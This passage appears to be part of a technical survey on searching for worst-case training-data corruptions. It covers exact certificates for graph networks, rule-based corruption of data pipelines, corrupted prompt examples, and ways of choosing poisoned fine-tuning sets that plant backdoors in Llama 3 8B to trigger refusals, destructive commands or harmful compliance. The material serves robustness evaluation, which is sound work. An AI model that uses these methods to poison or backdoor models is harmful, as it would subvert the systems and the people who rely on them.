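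where y_i is the label of node i and α_i is the weight that training gives to it, between 0 and a fixed cap C.

**2. Replace training with its optimality conditions.** The adversary chooses labels ỹ, and training then determines the weights α. This inner problem is convex, so a set of weights is a correct result of training exactly when every labelled node satisfies one of three conditions:

- α_i = 0 and ỹ_i·p_i is at least 1;
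- α_i is between 0 and C, and ỹ_i·p_i equals 1;
- α_i = C and ỹ_i·p_i is at most 1.

The search can now treat the labels and the weights as unknowns in a single problem. Any values that meet the conditions give a corrupted training set and the classifier it produces.

**3. Remove the products.** The conditions still multiply unknowns together, as in ỹ_i·α_i, which makes the problem hard to solve. But ỹ_i can only be +1 or −1, so the product is either α_i or −α_i. A new variable z_i can stand for it if it satisfies

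−α_i ≤ z_i ≤ α_i and α_i − C(1 − ỹ_i) ≤ z_i ≤ C(1 + ỹ_i) − α_i.

If ỹ_i = 1, the lower limit in the second constraint is α_i, so z_i must equal α_i. If ỹ_i = −1, the upper limit is −α_i, so z_i must equal −α_i. The same technique handles the remaining products, and on/off variables record which of the three conditions applies to each node, all without approximation.

**4. A solver searches for the worst attack.** The result is a mixed-integer linear program. Its constraints are all linear, but some variables, three for each labelled node, can only be 0 or 1. The solver fixes some of these variables, calculates an upper limit on the damage still possible, and abandons that branch if the limit is no higher than the damage of an attack it has already found. Unlike beam search, it discards a branch only after proving that the branch contains no better attack.

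### One test node or the whole test set

The simplest version of this program determines whether any permitted set of flips can change the prediction for one test node. If none can, that prediction has a sample-wise certificate. The solver repeats this for each test node, and the worst flips may differ from node to node.

A real adversary corrupts the training set once, so the same label flips affect every test prediction. The collective certificate accounts for this by adding an on/off variable for each test node, which is on if the node's prediction changes. The solver then maximises the number that are on. Sabanayagam and colleagues report the certified ratio, the share of predictions that stay the same under the worst single set of flips. The damage is 100% minus this ratio, so it counts all changed predictions, including those that were originally wrong, and does not measure lost accuracy.

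A made-up example shows how much the two certificates can differ. Nine labelled nodes, all with the same label, form three groups of three. Each of three test nodes takes the majority label of its own group.

| Flips allowed | Predictions that survive separate attacks | Predictions that survive one shared attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 2 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
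| 4 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 5 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 6 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

An adversary can change any single prediction with two flips but needs six to change them all. Attacking all the predictions together also produces small plateaus, because every second flip only makes the next one effective.

The difference was also large on real data. On a two-class version of Cora-ML with 20 labelled nodes, four label flips could change any individual prediction of any of the graph networks, but no single set of four flips could change more than 56.4% of a GCN's predictions.

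The worst flips for one test node are easy to find when C is small enough that every weight α_i stays at C whatever the labels are. This holds whenever C times the sum of |Q_ij| over j is at most 1 for every labelled node i. The prediction is then a weighted vote of the labels, and the ranking that Mohgaonkar and colleagues use, described earlier, finds the worst flips. Ranking does not solve the collective problem, because the best flips against one node may have no effect on another.

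### The plateau in the exact results

Sabanayagam and colleagues computed collective certificates on two-class versions of several citation and web networks, on Polblogs (a network of political blogs from the 2004 US election), and on synthetic graphs of 200 nodes. They compared seven graph architectures and an ordinary neural network that ignores the edges. The graph architectures include GCN, SGC (a GCN without its nonlinear step), and APPNP (which spreads predictions through the graph in a way similar to Google's PageRank).

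In the tasks below, ten nodes in each class had labels, so a budget of 5% allowed one flip. The table gives the percentage of test predictions that did not change, averaged over five random repetitions.

| Flips (of 20 labels) | Polblogs, GCN | Cora-ML, GCN | Cora-ML, APPNP | Synthetic, GCN | Synthetic, SGC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 73.2 | 86.4 | 89.6 | 85.7 | 93.5 |
| 2 | 42.4 | 55.6 | 62.4 | 67.0 | 88.9 |
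| 3 | 42.0 | 46.8 | 45.6 | 48.0 | 82.3 |
| 4 | 42.0 | 43.6 | 42.8 | 44.7 | 67.0 |
| 5 | 42.0 | 43.6 | 42.0 | 40.8 | 50.0 |
| 6 | 42.0 | 41.6 | 38.8 | 34.7 | 27.6 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 8.4 | 0.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 |

The clearest plateau is on Polblogs. Two flips changed more than half of the GCN's predictions, but raising the budget from two to six flips only lowered the average from 42.4% to 42.0%. That is one prediction out of 250, since each of the five repetitions had 50 test nodes. The average was the same for three to six flips. Because a larger budget can never reduce worst-case damage, the damage must also have stayed the same in every repetition over that range.

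Damage then rose sharply between six and ten flips. Sabanayagam and colleagues did not test the budgets in between, so it isn't clear whether it rose in one jump or several.

In their paper's summary, Sabanayagam and colleagues claim a plateau for every data set and architecture, but their detailed results do not support this. SGC's certified ratio on the synthetic graphs fell faster at intermediate budgets than at small ones. On the two-class version of Citeseer, another citation network, the GCN lost between 6 and 8.4 percentage points with each increase in the budget from 10% to 30%. They acknowledge that the effect is weaker on this data set, and identify it in some architectures by comparing the fall between budgets of 10% and 30% with the fall between 30% and 50%. For GIN, these falls are 17.6 and 22.4 points, which is closer to a slight change in slope than a plateau.

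The budget can also change which model looks best. On Cora-ML, the ordinary neural network kept 66.0% of its predictions after one flip, 20 points less than the GCN. After ten flips it kept 17.2%, about twice the GCN's share.

### Possible causes

Sabanayagam and colleagues say the cause of the plateau is still unclear. Polblogs has no node features, which suggests that the effect is stronger when most of the information is in the edges. Adding more edges to the synthetic graphs also produced a plateau. But the graph can't be the whole explanation, because the ordinary neural network, which doesn't use it, also had almost the same certified ratio at four flips as at three on the synthetic data.

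Another possible explanation, which they do not test, is that a few flips are enough to make the classifier put every test node in the same class. The nodes it had already put in that class would keep their predictions. An adversary would choose the class it had predicted less often, so somewhat less than half of the predictions would survive, which fits the figures of around 42%. To change the rest, the adversary would have to make the classifier swap the two classes, which would probably take many more flips. Listing the predictions that survive on the plateau would be an easy way to check this.

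### Why a flat curve from an attack means less

The plateau in the exact results is a property of the learner, since the solver proved that no set of four or five flips on Cora-ML could change more than 56.4% of the GCN's predictions on average over the five repetitions. A fifth flip therefore adds nothing to the best four-flip attack on these classifiers, whatever method the adversary uses to choose it.

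A heuristic attack's curve may be flat because extra edits do no harm, or because the search can't find the harmful ones, as happened with greedy search on the synthesizer.

Gosch and colleagues obtained a flat accuracy curve of this kind when they attacked a vote of 800 graph networks. They worked out which edges to change to damage a single GCN, then made the same changes to the data behind the vote. They think accuracy held steady partly because splitting the graph diluted the changes, and partly because they had not designed the attack for a vote. They know of no established way to run the usual gradient-based attacks on the whole ensemble, so the flat curve is weak evidence about what a better attack could do.

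A weak attack can also hide a real plateau. Suppose the true worst-case damage is 56% at three, four and five flips, but a heuristic search finds attacks that do 40%, 48% and 55%. Its curve rises steadily only because the search gets closer to the true value with each added flip. This may be one reason attacks had not revealed the plateau.

### Wide networks, few labels and long solver runs

The exact results apply to infinitely wide networks. The output of a network of finite width w differs from the infinite-width output by an amount at most proportional to ln(w)/√w, with a probability that approaches 1 as w grows. The constants in this bound are unknown, so nobody can calculate how wide a particular network must be for the certificate to apply. The kernel also averages over random starting weights, whereas an actual network has just one set of them.

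The solver's running time can grow exponentially with the number of labels. Gosch and colleagues consider the method practical for 20 to 40 labels in two-class tasks, and elsewhere give an upper limit of 100 to 200. Mohgaonkar and colleagues put the limit at a few hundred. On the two-class version of Cora-ML, a sample-wise certificate took seconds to minutes, while a collective certificate took 4.2 hours on average and, in rare cases, up to three days.

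For data sets this small, exhaustive search might have been faster, although Sabanayagam and colleagues call it infeasible beyond one or two flips. There are only 2^20, or about a million, ways to assign two labels to 20 nodes, and once the kernel is known, each requires training a support vector machine on 20 points. If that takes a millisecond, an evaluator could try every assignment in under 18 minutes, find the worst case for every budget, and check the solver's answers. With 200 labels, however, there are about 82 billion ways to flip six, and trying them all would take 2.6 years at the same speed.

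The program needs a separate set of variables for each class, so it grows with the number of classes. The exact version ran on Citeseer with all six classes but took too long on Cora-ML with all seven. Sabanayagam and colleagues devised a faster version that lets the adversary flip labels separately for each class. This adversary has more freedom than a real one, so the faster version may fail to certify some robust predictions, but on Citeseer the results were almost identical. With 1% of labels flipped, the exact method certified 35.3% of SGC's predictions as both correct and robust, and the faster one certified 34.7%.

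Gosch and colleagues compared the exact method with their own voting defence on a two-class version of Cora-ML. With 5% of labels flipped, certified accuracy was 68.7% for the exact method and 66.5% for the vote. With 10% flipped, it was 32.6% for the exact method and 36.2% for the vote. The vote's certificate is only a lower bound, but it can still be higher because it applies to a different classifier.

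### Encoding the training run itself

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, February 2026) removed the need for infinite width. Its mixed-integer program encodes the whole computation from the corrupted data to the test-set predictions, including every step of gradient descent, instead of replacing training with conditions on its final result. The answer is exact for the model trained from given starting weights with a given order of examples, so a different random seed requires a new certificate.

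The program is harder to solve because the model's weights are now unknown at every step. In a network with several layers, the program multiplies these weights by other unknowns that can take any value in a range. The trick with z_i works only if one of the two factors can take only two values, so the program keeps the products as quadratic constraints. Each training step also makes the program larger.

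The formulation covers neural networks with several layers, but the experiments used a single linear layer.

| Data | Training examples | Task | Corruption tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iris | 80 | tell two species of flower apart | replace up to 8 examples with arbitrary ones |
| Diabetes | 320 | predict how far the disease progresses | shift up to 50 target values by at most 0.5 each |
| Halfmoons | 100 | separate two crescent-shaped clusters | flip labels |

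On Iris, the model trained for 16 gradient steps, making four passes through the data in batches of 20. On Diabetes, the adversary aimed to prevent training from converging, and the optimal attack made the training loss oscillate.

Sosnin and colleagues gave the solver one hour for each problem. On Halfmoons, the solver could prove which attack was worst only for budgets of up to five flips. With six or more flips, it still produced a valid upper limit on the damage, but couldn't show that any attack reached that limit.

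They did not compare their exact results with published heuristic attacks, so the experiments don't show how much damage such attacks miss. They built a local search to help the solver. It starts from the best attack found so far, swaps a few corrupted examples for clean ones, and retrains the model on many of the resulting sets in parallel. Unlike greedy search, it can undo an earlier choice. On Iris, the local search quickly found strong attacks. Tighter constraints sped up the proof but hardly improved the attacks.

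For label flips, the local search can also prove that an attack is the worst possible by trying every set of flips, which Sosnin and colleagues consider feasible up to about four flips. Halfmoons has around four million sets of up to four flips and 79 million of up to five. The mixed-integer program may therefore have extended the exact results on Halfmoons by only one flip.

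## Corruption search in data pipelines and language models

For a regression or a small graph network, an evaluator can replace most of the retraining with a formula or a solver. She can't do this for a large language model, or for a pipeline that cleans a table, fills in its missing values and then trains a model on it. Scoring one corruption then takes a full run of the system, so she has to reduce the number of runs. She can try only corruptions that follow a simple rule, or replace most of the runs with a quick prediction of the damage. If those predictions are wrong, even a perfect search can miss the most damaging corruption.

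### Searching over rules instead of rows

SAVAGE, a tool that *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* introduced in June 2025, looks for rules that corrupt many rows at once. Its developers chose rules because errors in real tables are rarely random. They examined more than 1,100 columns with missing values in 398 public census tables. In 91% of the columns, they could predict from the rest of the table which values were missing, with an F1 score above 0.9. (F1 rewards a classifier for finding the positive cases and penalises false alarms; the maximum is 1.)

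One rule that SAVAGE found deletes values from the records of people who have type 2 diabetes, no family history of diabetes and at most two pregnancies. The search for such a rule chooses the attributes, the range of values for each, and the probability of an error in matching rows. The user limits the share of rows that a rule may affect.

SAVAGE divides these choices between two levels. The upper level is a beam search over sets of attributes.

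1. Start with every rule that uses a single attribute.
2. Tune the ranges and the error probability of each rule to do as much damage as possible.
3. Keep the w most damaging rules, including any from earlier rounds.
4. Extend each of them by one more attribute in every possible way and return to step 2. Stop if a round brings no improvement or the rules reach a maximum length.

The tuning in step 2, which is the lower level, uses Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each trial based on the results of earlier ones. SAVAGE first runs the pipeline with a few random settings and splits them into the most damaging ones and the rest. It estimates how densely each group covers the space of possible settings, then tries the setting where the damaging group's density is highest relative to the other group's. After each run it updates both estimates. The method needs only the pipeline's final performance,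 so it also works with cleaning steps that gradient-based attacks can't handle.

The stopping rule could produce a failure like the one on the synthesizer. Adding an attribute to a rule never makes the worst case milder, because the new attribute's range can cover every value and leave the rule's effect unchanged. But the worst case can stay the same for a round. If two further attributes do harm only in combination, adding either one alone brings no gain, so the search stops before it tries any rule that contains both. A wider beam would not prevent this.

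### Comparisons with random search and earlier attacks

The developers compared the beam search with 100 randomly chosen sets of attributes, which they tuned in the same way. They used Adult, a census data set for predicting who earns more than $50,000, with corruption limited to 50% of the rows. The table shows the AUC of the resulting model, which is the probability that it ranks a random high earner above a random low earner. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

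| Cleaning method | AUC, random search | AUC, beam search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean imputation | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| Median imputation | 0.79 | 0.36 |
| Iterative imputation | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Nearest-neighbour imputation | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| H2O | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| Diffprep | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| BoostClean | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| AutoSklearn | 0.75 | 0.40 |

Beam search found more damaging rules than random search in all eight cases, and in seven of them the difference was more than 0.25. These results support only the claim that structured search outperforms random search, because no experiment compares beam search with greedy search. The developers don't report or vary the beam width, and their worked example uses a width of 1, which is greedy search.

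Some of the advantage may also come from restricting the search, since SAVAGE considers only rules that depend on the label and on the column where the errors occur. To check that this excluded nothing important, the developers tried all 5,619 possible choices of attributes on a smaller data set about employees. The restriction removed 69% of the choices but kept all 16 that lowered AUC by at least 0.24. A hundred random picks would include at least one of those 16 about 25% of the time without the restriction and 61% with it. The developers do not say whether their random search used the restriction.

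Their exhaustive results could also show how greedy search compares with beam search, because a search of any width could look up its scores in them without rerunning the pipeline.

SAVAGE also did more damage than the five handwritten rules that an earlier benchmark, Shades-of-Null, had tested on the diabetes data. With 10% of rows affected, F1 fell from 0.95 to 0.88 under the benchmark's rules and to 0.81 under the rule from SAVAGE. With 30% affected, it fell to 0.87 and 0.36. The developers explain that SAVAGE could make errors depend on the diagnosis itself, which the handwritten rules did not do. At least part of the extra damage therefore came from a larger candidate pool, and a better search of the old pool might not have achieved it.

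The same caution applies to the developers' comparison with BackGrad and GradCancel, two published poisoning methods that use a model's gradients to decide how to alter the data. The developers ran all the attacks on the Adult dataset, using BoostClean to repair the data before training a logistic regression on it.

| Attack | AUC, 10% of rows | AUC, 30% of rows | AUC, 50% of rows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
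| Random corruption, worst of 100 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| BackGrad | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| GradCancel | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| SAVAGE | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.42 |

The difference is largest at small budgets and almost disappears at 50%. But SAVAGE also makes different kinds of edits from the other two methods, which were designed without a cleaning step in mind, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to the beam search.

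A third attack, SubPop, adds mislabelled rows to one group of people's data to harm the model's performance on that group. In tests on 20 random groups, SAVAGE lowered the group's AUC more than twice as much as SubPop in more than 90% of cases. The most harmful errors were sometimes in other groups' rows, which SubPop never changes.

### One corrupted example in a prompt

A language model can also learn from examples in its prompt, without retraining. Si and Zhang tested this on 20 string tasks like the ones they gave their synthesizer. Each task had one prompt with correct examples and another with one example corrupted. They sent every prompt as a separate request and used a fixed program to extract the answers, so no other model had to judge them.

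| Model | Accuracy, clean prompt | Accuracy, one example corrupted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) | 100% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 100% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3.7-plus | 75% | 15% |

All of the tasks have margin 1, so after the edit the rival program fits the whole prompt and the intended one no longer does. A model that infers the rule perfectly from the corrupted prompt would therefore always give the wrong answer. The drop to 0% shows how closely the models follow the examples, and they probably could not have done better without more information about what the user wanted.

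This also explains why the weakest model looks the most robust if we measure only the drop. Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a small model that Si and Zhang ran locally, fell from 50% to 25%. Its drop was smaller because it started from a lower score, and probably also because it was worse at picking up the corrupted rule.

Si and Zhang present the test as a check on the scope of their results. Twenty tasks are too few to estimate rates precisely, and even a score of 0 out of 20 is compatible with a true accuracy of up to about 16%. They also report no prompts with random errors, so the test doesn't show how much less such errors would harm these models.

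The test allows only one edit, so it cannot show which search is better. A test that compared them would be easy to run, because the evaluator only has to send prompts. On 20 tasks with six examples and margin 2, exhaustive search with a budget of two edits would take 153 prompts per task, or 3,060 per model, if each prompt tests one new input. Greedy search would take 33 per task. Greedy search might do better here than it did on the synthesizer if the evaluator can see the model's probabilities, because the first corrupted example may lower the probability of the right answer without yet changing the model's answer.

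### Random sets of poisoned examples

Retraining becomes unavoidable when the poisoned examples are in a model's fine-tuning data. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors, which make a model behave normally until a trigger, such as a certain phrase, appears in the prompt. Evaluators usually fix the number of poisoned examples, draw them at random from a pool and measure how often the trigger works. Muhamed and colleagues held the model, clean data, trigger and number of poisoned examples fixed, and found that the choice of poisoned examples alone could determine whether the attack was weak or strong.

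They tested three behaviours in Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta: refusing harmless requests, answering with a destructive command, and agreeing to harmful requests. The table shows how often the trigger worked on new prompts.

| How the evaluator chooses the set | Refusal | Command | Compliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of 1,500 random sets | 4% | 39% | 28% |
| Best of 1,500 random sets | 39% | 76% | 52% |
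| Learned score, 1,500 fine-tuning runs | 72% | 92% | 67% |
| Greedy search with real measurements | 76% | 97% | 61% |

An evaluator who reported the average for the refusal behaviour would put the risk at 4%, even though a set of the same size works 76% of the time. The best of 1,500 random sets reaches only about half that rate.

Greedy search did well here, although the refusal task has a plateau like the synthesizer's. The sets it built had a success rate of 0% with two examples, 33% with three and 76% with four. Of the random sets of four, 82% never worked. Muhamed and colleagues got around the plateau by comparing sets on a loss that measures how unlikely the target response is under the model. This loss can fall before the model gives that response, so it plays the same role as the gap between the two programs' errors in the synthesizer.

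Refitting after each choice also helped, as it did in regression. Greedy search gave 76%, while taking the four examples with the lowest individual losses gave 49%.

Greedy search did worse on the compliance behaviour, where each set had only two examples. It reached 61%, while the learned score reached 74% when Muhamed and colleagues used 3,000 runs. The most likely explanation is that the best pair doesn't contain the best single example, as in the regression with points A, B, C and D. The loss may also have ranked some pairs differently than their success rates on new prompts would.

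The main problem with greedy search is how long it takes. In the small version of these tests, one run takes about three minutes on a single high-end GPU, and greedy search for the refusal behaviour needs about 3,600 runs, or seven and a half days. In the full version, one run takes 40 minutes, and choosing nine examples from 900 would require about 8,000 runs, or more than seven months on the same GPU.

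### When a stronger search gives a worse result

To save runs, Muhamed and colleagues trained a small model to predict how well a set of poisoned examples would work. They used it to score a very large number of sets and ran the real test only on a few that scored highly. The search then takes little compute, but the score it maximises is only an estimate.

They compared two ways of searching with this score. Best-of-N sampling scores N random sets and tests the top few. Greedy exchange starts from a complete set and repeatedly swaps one example for another when the swap raises the score. Unlike the greedy searches in the previous sections, it can undo earlier choices.

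| Search of the learned score | Refusal | Command | Compliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best-of-N sampling | 67% | 88% | 62% |
| Greedy exchange | 72% | 92% | 54% |

Greedy exchange did better on two behaviours and worse on the third. Muhamed and colleagues report that searching more aggressively, with greedy exchange or reinforcement learning, could produce sets that had higher predicted scores but worked less often.

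The same thing happened more clearly with TRAK, an older method that estimates the influence of each example separately. Muhamed and colleagues scored each set by adding up these estimates, then tested the ten highest-scoring sets on SmolLM, a much smaller model. When they enlarged the pool from 900 examples to 50,000, the top scores rose, but the best success rate among those ten sets fell from 36% to 16%. Giving an adversary more examples to choose from can't make the worst case milder, so the fall came entirely from the method. With their learned score, the same change raised the success rate from 60% to 68%.

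A made-up example shows how a better search can lead to a worse answer.

| Corruption | Predicted damage | True damage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.10 |

A weak search that scores only A and B returns B, the most damaging corruption. A search that scores all three returns C, which does less than a quarter of B's damage. The more candidates a search considers, the more chances it has to find one that the score badly overrates.

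If E* is the worst corruption in the pool, Ê is the one that the search returns, d is the true damage and s is the score, then the damage that the evaluator misses is

d(E*) − d(Ê) = [d(E*) − s(E*)] + [s(E*) − s(Ê)] + [s(Ê) − d(Ê)].

The first bracket is the amount by which the score underrates the worst corruption. The second is the part due to the search, and the third is the amount by which the score overrates the result. When the search returns C, the three are −0.05, −0.20 and 0.60, which sum to 0.35. A stronger search can only reduce the second bracket, and doing so may increase the third.

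On the synthesizer, the score equaled the true damage, so the first and third brackets were zero and all the missed damage came from the search. The extreme outlier in the regression tests is an example of the first bracket, because its influence score was almost zero even though deleting it would have reversed the slope.

An evaluator can limit the third bracket by running the real test on several high-scoring corruptions and keeping the most damaging. Muhamed and colleagues prove that the best corruption tested then falls short of the best one scored by at most the sum of two amounts:

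- the amount by which the score underrates the best one (zero if it overrates it);
- the smallest overestimate among the corruptions tested.

In the example, testing both B and C guarantees that the evaluator misses at most 0.05, and she in fact finds B. She can also add the test results to the score's training data, which helps correct the score for corruptions it had overrated.

SAVAGE similarly uses a faster substitute. For the slower cleaning tools, it searches for attributes on a pipeline with simple imputation, then tunes the ranges and probabilities on the real tool. This cut the time for Diffprep from over three hours to less than 20 minutes. For two other tools, H2O and BoostClean, a direct search gave an AUC within 0.01 of the substitute's. The developers also searched a 1% sample of 3.2 million mortgage applications, and the rules they found lowered AUC by more than 0.15 on the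 full data. Both checks suggest that using the substitute lost little, but neither compares the result with the true worst case.

Even real measurements can mislead if they vary from run to run. SAVAGE applies its errors at random to the rows that match a rule, and during the search it scores each setting with a single run. A setting may look worst partly because of the random errors in that run, so the evaluator should measure its damage again with new random errors before reporting it.

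A measurement can also depend on how the model trains. Muhamed and colleagues used full-batch training, which processes all the data at every step, because it gives reproducible results. When they doubled the amount of clean data, the poisoned sets they had selected with the learned score no longer worked at all. But under mini-batch training on the same data, success reached 71% with some random seeds. An evaluator who tested only full-batch training would have concluded that the extra clean data removed the threat.

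## When one-step search is enough and when it is not

Greedy search missed every two-edit attack on Si and Zhang's synthesizer, but it came close to the worst case on most of the regressions that Konrad and Kuschnig tested. The main difference between these cases is how the damage from separate edits combines. Greedy search provably does well when each edit does its share of the damage by itself, but it can miss every harmful combination when edits do harm only together.

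### Diminishing returns

Let f(A) be the damage that a set of edits A causes. The function f has diminishing returns, or is submodular, if an edit never adds more damage to a larger set of edits than to a smaller set contained in it. In symbols, for any set A inside a set B and any edit x outside B,

f(A + x) − f(A) ≥ f(B + x) − f(B).

Suppose a learner needs several training rows to answer each held-out question and gets it wrong if any of those rows is corrupt. Corrupting a second row may affect questions the learner already gets wrong because of the first, so it adds no more errors than it would alone.

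In 1978, George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved that greedy search on such a function reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest value that any k choices can give. For corruption search, this requires that:

- damage has diminishing returns;
- damage starts at zero, and an extra edit never reduces it;
- the search may combine any k edits from the pool;
- the search measures damage exactly.

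The toy filter on which a third deletion undid the damage violates the second condition. The third condition holds for deletions and for flips between two labels. If each row has several possible replacements, greedy search can use up a row on the wrong replacement, and the proof no longer applies as it stands.

To prove this, let OPT be the most damage that k edits can cause, and let G be the set of edits that greedy search has chosen so far.

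1. Adding all of the best edits to G would raise the damage to at least OPT, because extra edits never reduce it. Together they would therefore gain at least OPT − f(G).
2. Because of diminishing returns, their separate gains add up to at least their joint gain. There are at most k of them, so at least one would gain (OPT − f(G))/k or more by itself.
3. Greedy search picks the edit with the largest gain, so it gains at least that much.

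Each round therefore closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap. After k rounds, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of OPT, which is always less than 1/e, or about 37%. Greedy search is guaranteed to reach at least 75% of the worst case with two edits and 70% with three.

Under these conditions, a failed greedy search would be strong evidence of robustness. Greedy search would find at least 63% of the worst-case damage, so if it found none, no attack in the pool could work.

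The guarantee is about the amount of damage, but evaluators often ask a yes-or-no question. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether two edits can lower accuracy by 20 points. If the worst case is a fall of 21 points, greedy search could find a fall of only 16, which is within the guarantee, and she would wrongly conclude that two edits can't do it.

### Two edits that work only together

Suppose the pool contains four edits, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. Damage is 1 if the adversary makes both *a* and *b*, and 0 otherwise. Making *b* on the clean set adds no damage, but making it after *a* adds 1, so returns increase. Step 2 of the proof then fails, because the separate gains of *a* and *b* add up to 0 and their joint gain is 1.

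With a budget of two, a greedy search that happens to start with c or d ends with zero damage, so greedy search can't be guaranteed to achieve even 1% of the worst-case damage here.

The synthesizer behaves like this at margins 2 and 3. Its answer has spare support in the training data, so it survives the first edit. Majority votes and regressions with several nearly identical points also have spare support. In all of these cases, the last edit in an attack can do most or all of the damage. Greedy search is therefore least reliable on learners that can withstand a single edit, which are also the ones an evaluator is most likely to think are robust.

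### The submodularity ratio

Many learners fall between these extremes. Das and Kempe (2011), in *Submodular meets Spectral*, introduced a number that measures where a function lies. They were studying how to choose explanatory variables for a regression, but their definition applies to any non-negative score. Let U be the set that greedy search returns. The submodularity ratio γ is the minimum of

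(sum of f(L + x) − f(L) over the edits x in S) / (f(L ∪ S) − f(L)),

taken over every set L inside U and every set S of at most k further edits. It compares what the edits in S gain separately with what they gain together, at the point where the comparison is least favourable. A function is submodular exactly when the ratio is at least 1 for every U and k. For edits a and b above, it is 0.

The proof changes only in step 2, where one of the best edits now gains at least γ/k of the remaining gap. Greedy search therefore reaches at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the worst case, which is 39% for γ = 0.5, 10% for γ = 0.1 and 0% for γ = 0. Das and Kempe proved this for R², the share of variance that a regression explains. *Scalable Greedy Feature Selection via Weak Submodularity* (2017) calls functions with a ratio between 0 and 1 "weakly submodular" and notes that greedy search still has guarantees for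 them.

In the four-point regression where greedy search missed the best pair of deletions, it deleted A first. After that, deleting either B or C alone lowers the slope by a further 0.375, while deleting both lowers it by 1.5. Leaving aside D, whose deletion raises the slope, the ratio is therefore (0.375 + 0.375)/1.5 = 0.5. For two deletions, this ratio guarantees that greedy search achieves at least 44% of the largest possible fall. It actually achieved 78%, lowering the slope by 0.625 when the largest possible fall was 0.8.

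Greedy search can fail when the ratio is low, but it doesn't always. In the earlier masking example, deleting P and Q together lowers the slope by 1.6, while their separate effects add up to 0.38, so the ratio is at most 0.24. Greedy search still found the best pair because P was also the most damaging single deletion.

Groups of identical points can make the ratio very small. Hu and colleagues' formula for duplicates implies that the ratio for m copies, each with leverage h, is at most (1 − mh)/(1 − h). For ten copies with a leverage of 0.099 each, this bound is 0.011, so the guarantee covers at most about 1% of the worst case.

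An evaluator can rarely calculate γ for a real learner, because that requires measuring the joint effect of every set S, which takes as much work as exhaustive search. For R², Das and Kempe showed that the smallest eigenvalue of the variables' covariance matrix is a lower bound on γ. On their data this bound was close to zero, but γ itself was much higher, which helps explain why greedy search did well there. There is no obvious equivalent of this bound for damage after retraining.

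Hu and colleagues doubt that the damage from deleting data points from a regression is submodular. The simplest approximation of the damage is submodular because it adds up the influence scores of the deleted points, but a more accurate approximation that includes interactions between pairs of points generally is not.

### Three ways for greedy search to fail

All the first edits scored the same on the synthesizer, so greedy search had no basis for choosing among them. On the four-point regression, the scores differed and were correct, but greedy search still started with the wrong edit because the best single edit was not part of the best pair.

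Scoring groups of edits can help a search avoid a misleading first step. Hu and colleagues suggest using the approximation with pairwise interactions to find clusters of similar points. Its estimate for c identical points includes a term that grows with c², so a cluster can stand out before the search deletes any points.

Greedy search can also fail solely because the score is wrong, as when influence scores miss an extreme outlier. Influence scores add up, so picking the k highest always gives the set with the highest total, and the search itself is correct.

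The wrong score can also fail to distinguish between points. Hu and colleagues give two examples, in which the evaluator looks for the deletions that most change either the size of the shift in the coefficients or the training loss. Both quantities are at their minimum on the full data, so their rate of change there is zero. Every point therefore gets an influence score of zero, even though deleting points changes both quantities. Refitting the regression without each point in turn would give scores that differ between points.

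The table shows how the cases in the earlier sections fit these categories.

| Learner | Edits | What the search missed | What found it | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| String synthesizer | change outputs | two-edit attacks on all 60 tasks | exhaustive search, beam of width 32 | no signal |
| Regression on four points | delete points | the pair that makes the slope negative | exact search, beam of width 2 | misleading first step |
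| Regression on the Mongolian microcredit trial | delete observations | part of the largest fall in the estimate | exact search | misleading first step |
| Regression with an extreme outlier | delete points | the outlier, when ranking by influence score | exact single-point effects | wrong score |
| Llama 3 8B, compliance backdoor | add poisoned examples | a set that worked 74% of the time (greedy: 61%) | learned score | probably a misleading first step |
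| SmolLM, backdoor chosen with TRAK | add poisoned examples | a set that worked 68% of the time (TRAK: 16%) | learned score | wrong score |
| Graph neural networks | flip labels | no comparison with greedy search | – | – |
| Data-cleaning pipelines | corrupt rows by rule | no comparison with greedy search | – | – |

Greedy search missed all of the damage only on the synthesizer.

An evaluator can recognise some of these failures from the search's records. If almost all the first-round scores are equal, the search had no signal. If the real damage is much lower than the score predicted, the score was wrong. A misleading first step does not show up in the records, so she has to run a different search to discover it.

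### Tabular classifiers: no gain from a wider beam

An earlier study, *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022), found no advantage in a wider beam for test-time attacks on classifiers that detect fraud, bots and risky loans. The attacker changes a record's features until the classifier misclassifies it. Each change has a price in dollars, and the prices add up. At each step, the greedy attack makes the change that moves the classifier's score furthest towards the wrong answer per dollar.

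The table compares three beam widths on a data set of about 600,000 financial transactions. It gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over three types of model.

| Spending limit | Greedy | Beam, w = 10 | Beam, w = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 | 45.32 | 45.32 | 45.32 |
| $30 | 56.57 | 56.01 | 56.53 |
| Value of the transaction | 56.22 | 55.65 | 56.18 |
| None | 68.20 | 56.01 | 56.53 |

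Kireev and colleagues chose greedy search because it was fastest, and they describe the success rates as equal to within a percentage point. The rates are that close in the first three rows, where the wider beams did the same or very slightly worse. With no spending limit, greedy search was about 12 percentage points ahead, a gap they don't discuss.

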